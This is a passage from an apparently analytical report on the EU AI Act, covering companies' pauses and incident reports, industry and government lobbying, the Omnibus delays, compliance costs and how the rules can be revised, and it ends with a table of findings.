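The pauses coincided with the start of enforcement, but both companies linked them to the break-ins, and OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, before the AI Office had sent any requests. The new powers may still have made the companies more cautious, since nobody can observe what they would have done without them.

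The case that the law changed companies' behavior is stronger for incident reports, because an American company has little commercial reason to tell officials in Brussels about an embarrassing failure. Both companies did so in July, before the Commission could fine them, so the duty to report may have had some force even without a penalty. They might also have volunteered the information to stay on good terms with a future regulator, which would be a more indirect effect of the same law.

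Two other facts count against the regime. A year after the duty to publish training summaries began, at least twenty companies had not complied. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Code did not prevent this because companies that sign it set their own limits for acceptable risk. The companies' answers about what they changed after the break-ins may provide better evidence, but the Commission has not published them.

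### How companies and governments shaped the text

Companies tried to influence the Act from early on. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, as Time magazine later reported, and the final Act does put such models under separate rules. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the national champions of France and Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The Parliament resisted, and the compromise put the heaviest duties only on the most capable models.

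Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, also complained in 2025 that AI developers had attended special workshops with the experts drafting the Code, while most other participants had far less access. Some of this extra access was reasonable, because the developers would have to carry out the Code and knew what was feasible. The American government also pressed the EU to abandon the Code, without success.

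In July 2025 about 40 chief executives asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused and said there would be "no grace period", according to AI CERTs. Four months later it proposed the Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

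The executives therefore got delays of 16 and 12 months for high-risk uses, but none for general-purpose models. The industry seems to have partly succeeded, but the evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk duties were late, which gave the Commission a reason for the delay other than lobbying. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The general-purpose rules also kept their timetable despite opposition from Meta and Washington, which is hard to explain if the regulator was captured.

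### Cost and competitiveness

Critics say the Act will make Europe fall further behind. AI CERTs cites consultancy surveys in which small and medium-sized companies expect to spend €50,000 to €200,000 on compliance in the first year, and suggests that large groups may budget eight figures. These estimates cover the Act as a whole, and few small companies train general-purpose models, let alone ones with systemic risk. The cost is minor for a frontier developer, since $50 million would be less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue at its July run rate.

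The argument is stronger for a European challenger, because the same cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Customers can also suffer if developers keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models that work with images, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was mainly about privacy law and the general-purpose duties did not yet apply.

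Europe's weak position also predates these rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who monitors the Act, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks the capital to finance its own alternatives. Nearly all frontier developers are foreign, so foreign companies bear most of the cost of the heaviest duties. Nobody appears to have measured how the general-purpose rules affect European investment, so neither side can prove its case. Creative-industry groups have also complained about how the EU is implementing the rules (Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*).

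### How the EU can revise the rules

The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold without a new statute, unless the Parliament or the national governments object. The Code is also easier to update than the Act, and formal technical standards should eventually replace it. The Parliament and the governments must vote to change the Act's wording, including the exemption for testing. The Omnibus passed in about eight months, which is quick for EU legislation but long enough for a developer to release several models.

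| Question | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms? | Mainly large harms to outsiders | Strong, from the legal text |
| Which instruments? | Management duties and disclosure, with no licence or insurance | Strong, from the legal text |
| Whom does it bind? | Developers above a computing threshold, but few companies that modify models | Strong on the text, weak on effects |
| What does it measure? | Mostly companies' own accounts of their safety work | Strong |
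| Who checks? | The AI Office, which has wide access rights but has announced no tests | Strong on powers, little record |
| Is the penalty credible? | Doubtful, with a small staff and no fines so far | Moderate |
| Did industry shape it? | Partly, though the general-purpose rules kept their timetable | Moderate |
| Did conduct change? | Probably more reporting, with no documented gain in safety | Weak |
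| Does it hurt competitiveness? | Unknown, with low costs for the largest developers | Weak |
| Can the EU revise it? | Easily for the threshold and the Code, slowly for the Act | Strong on the text |
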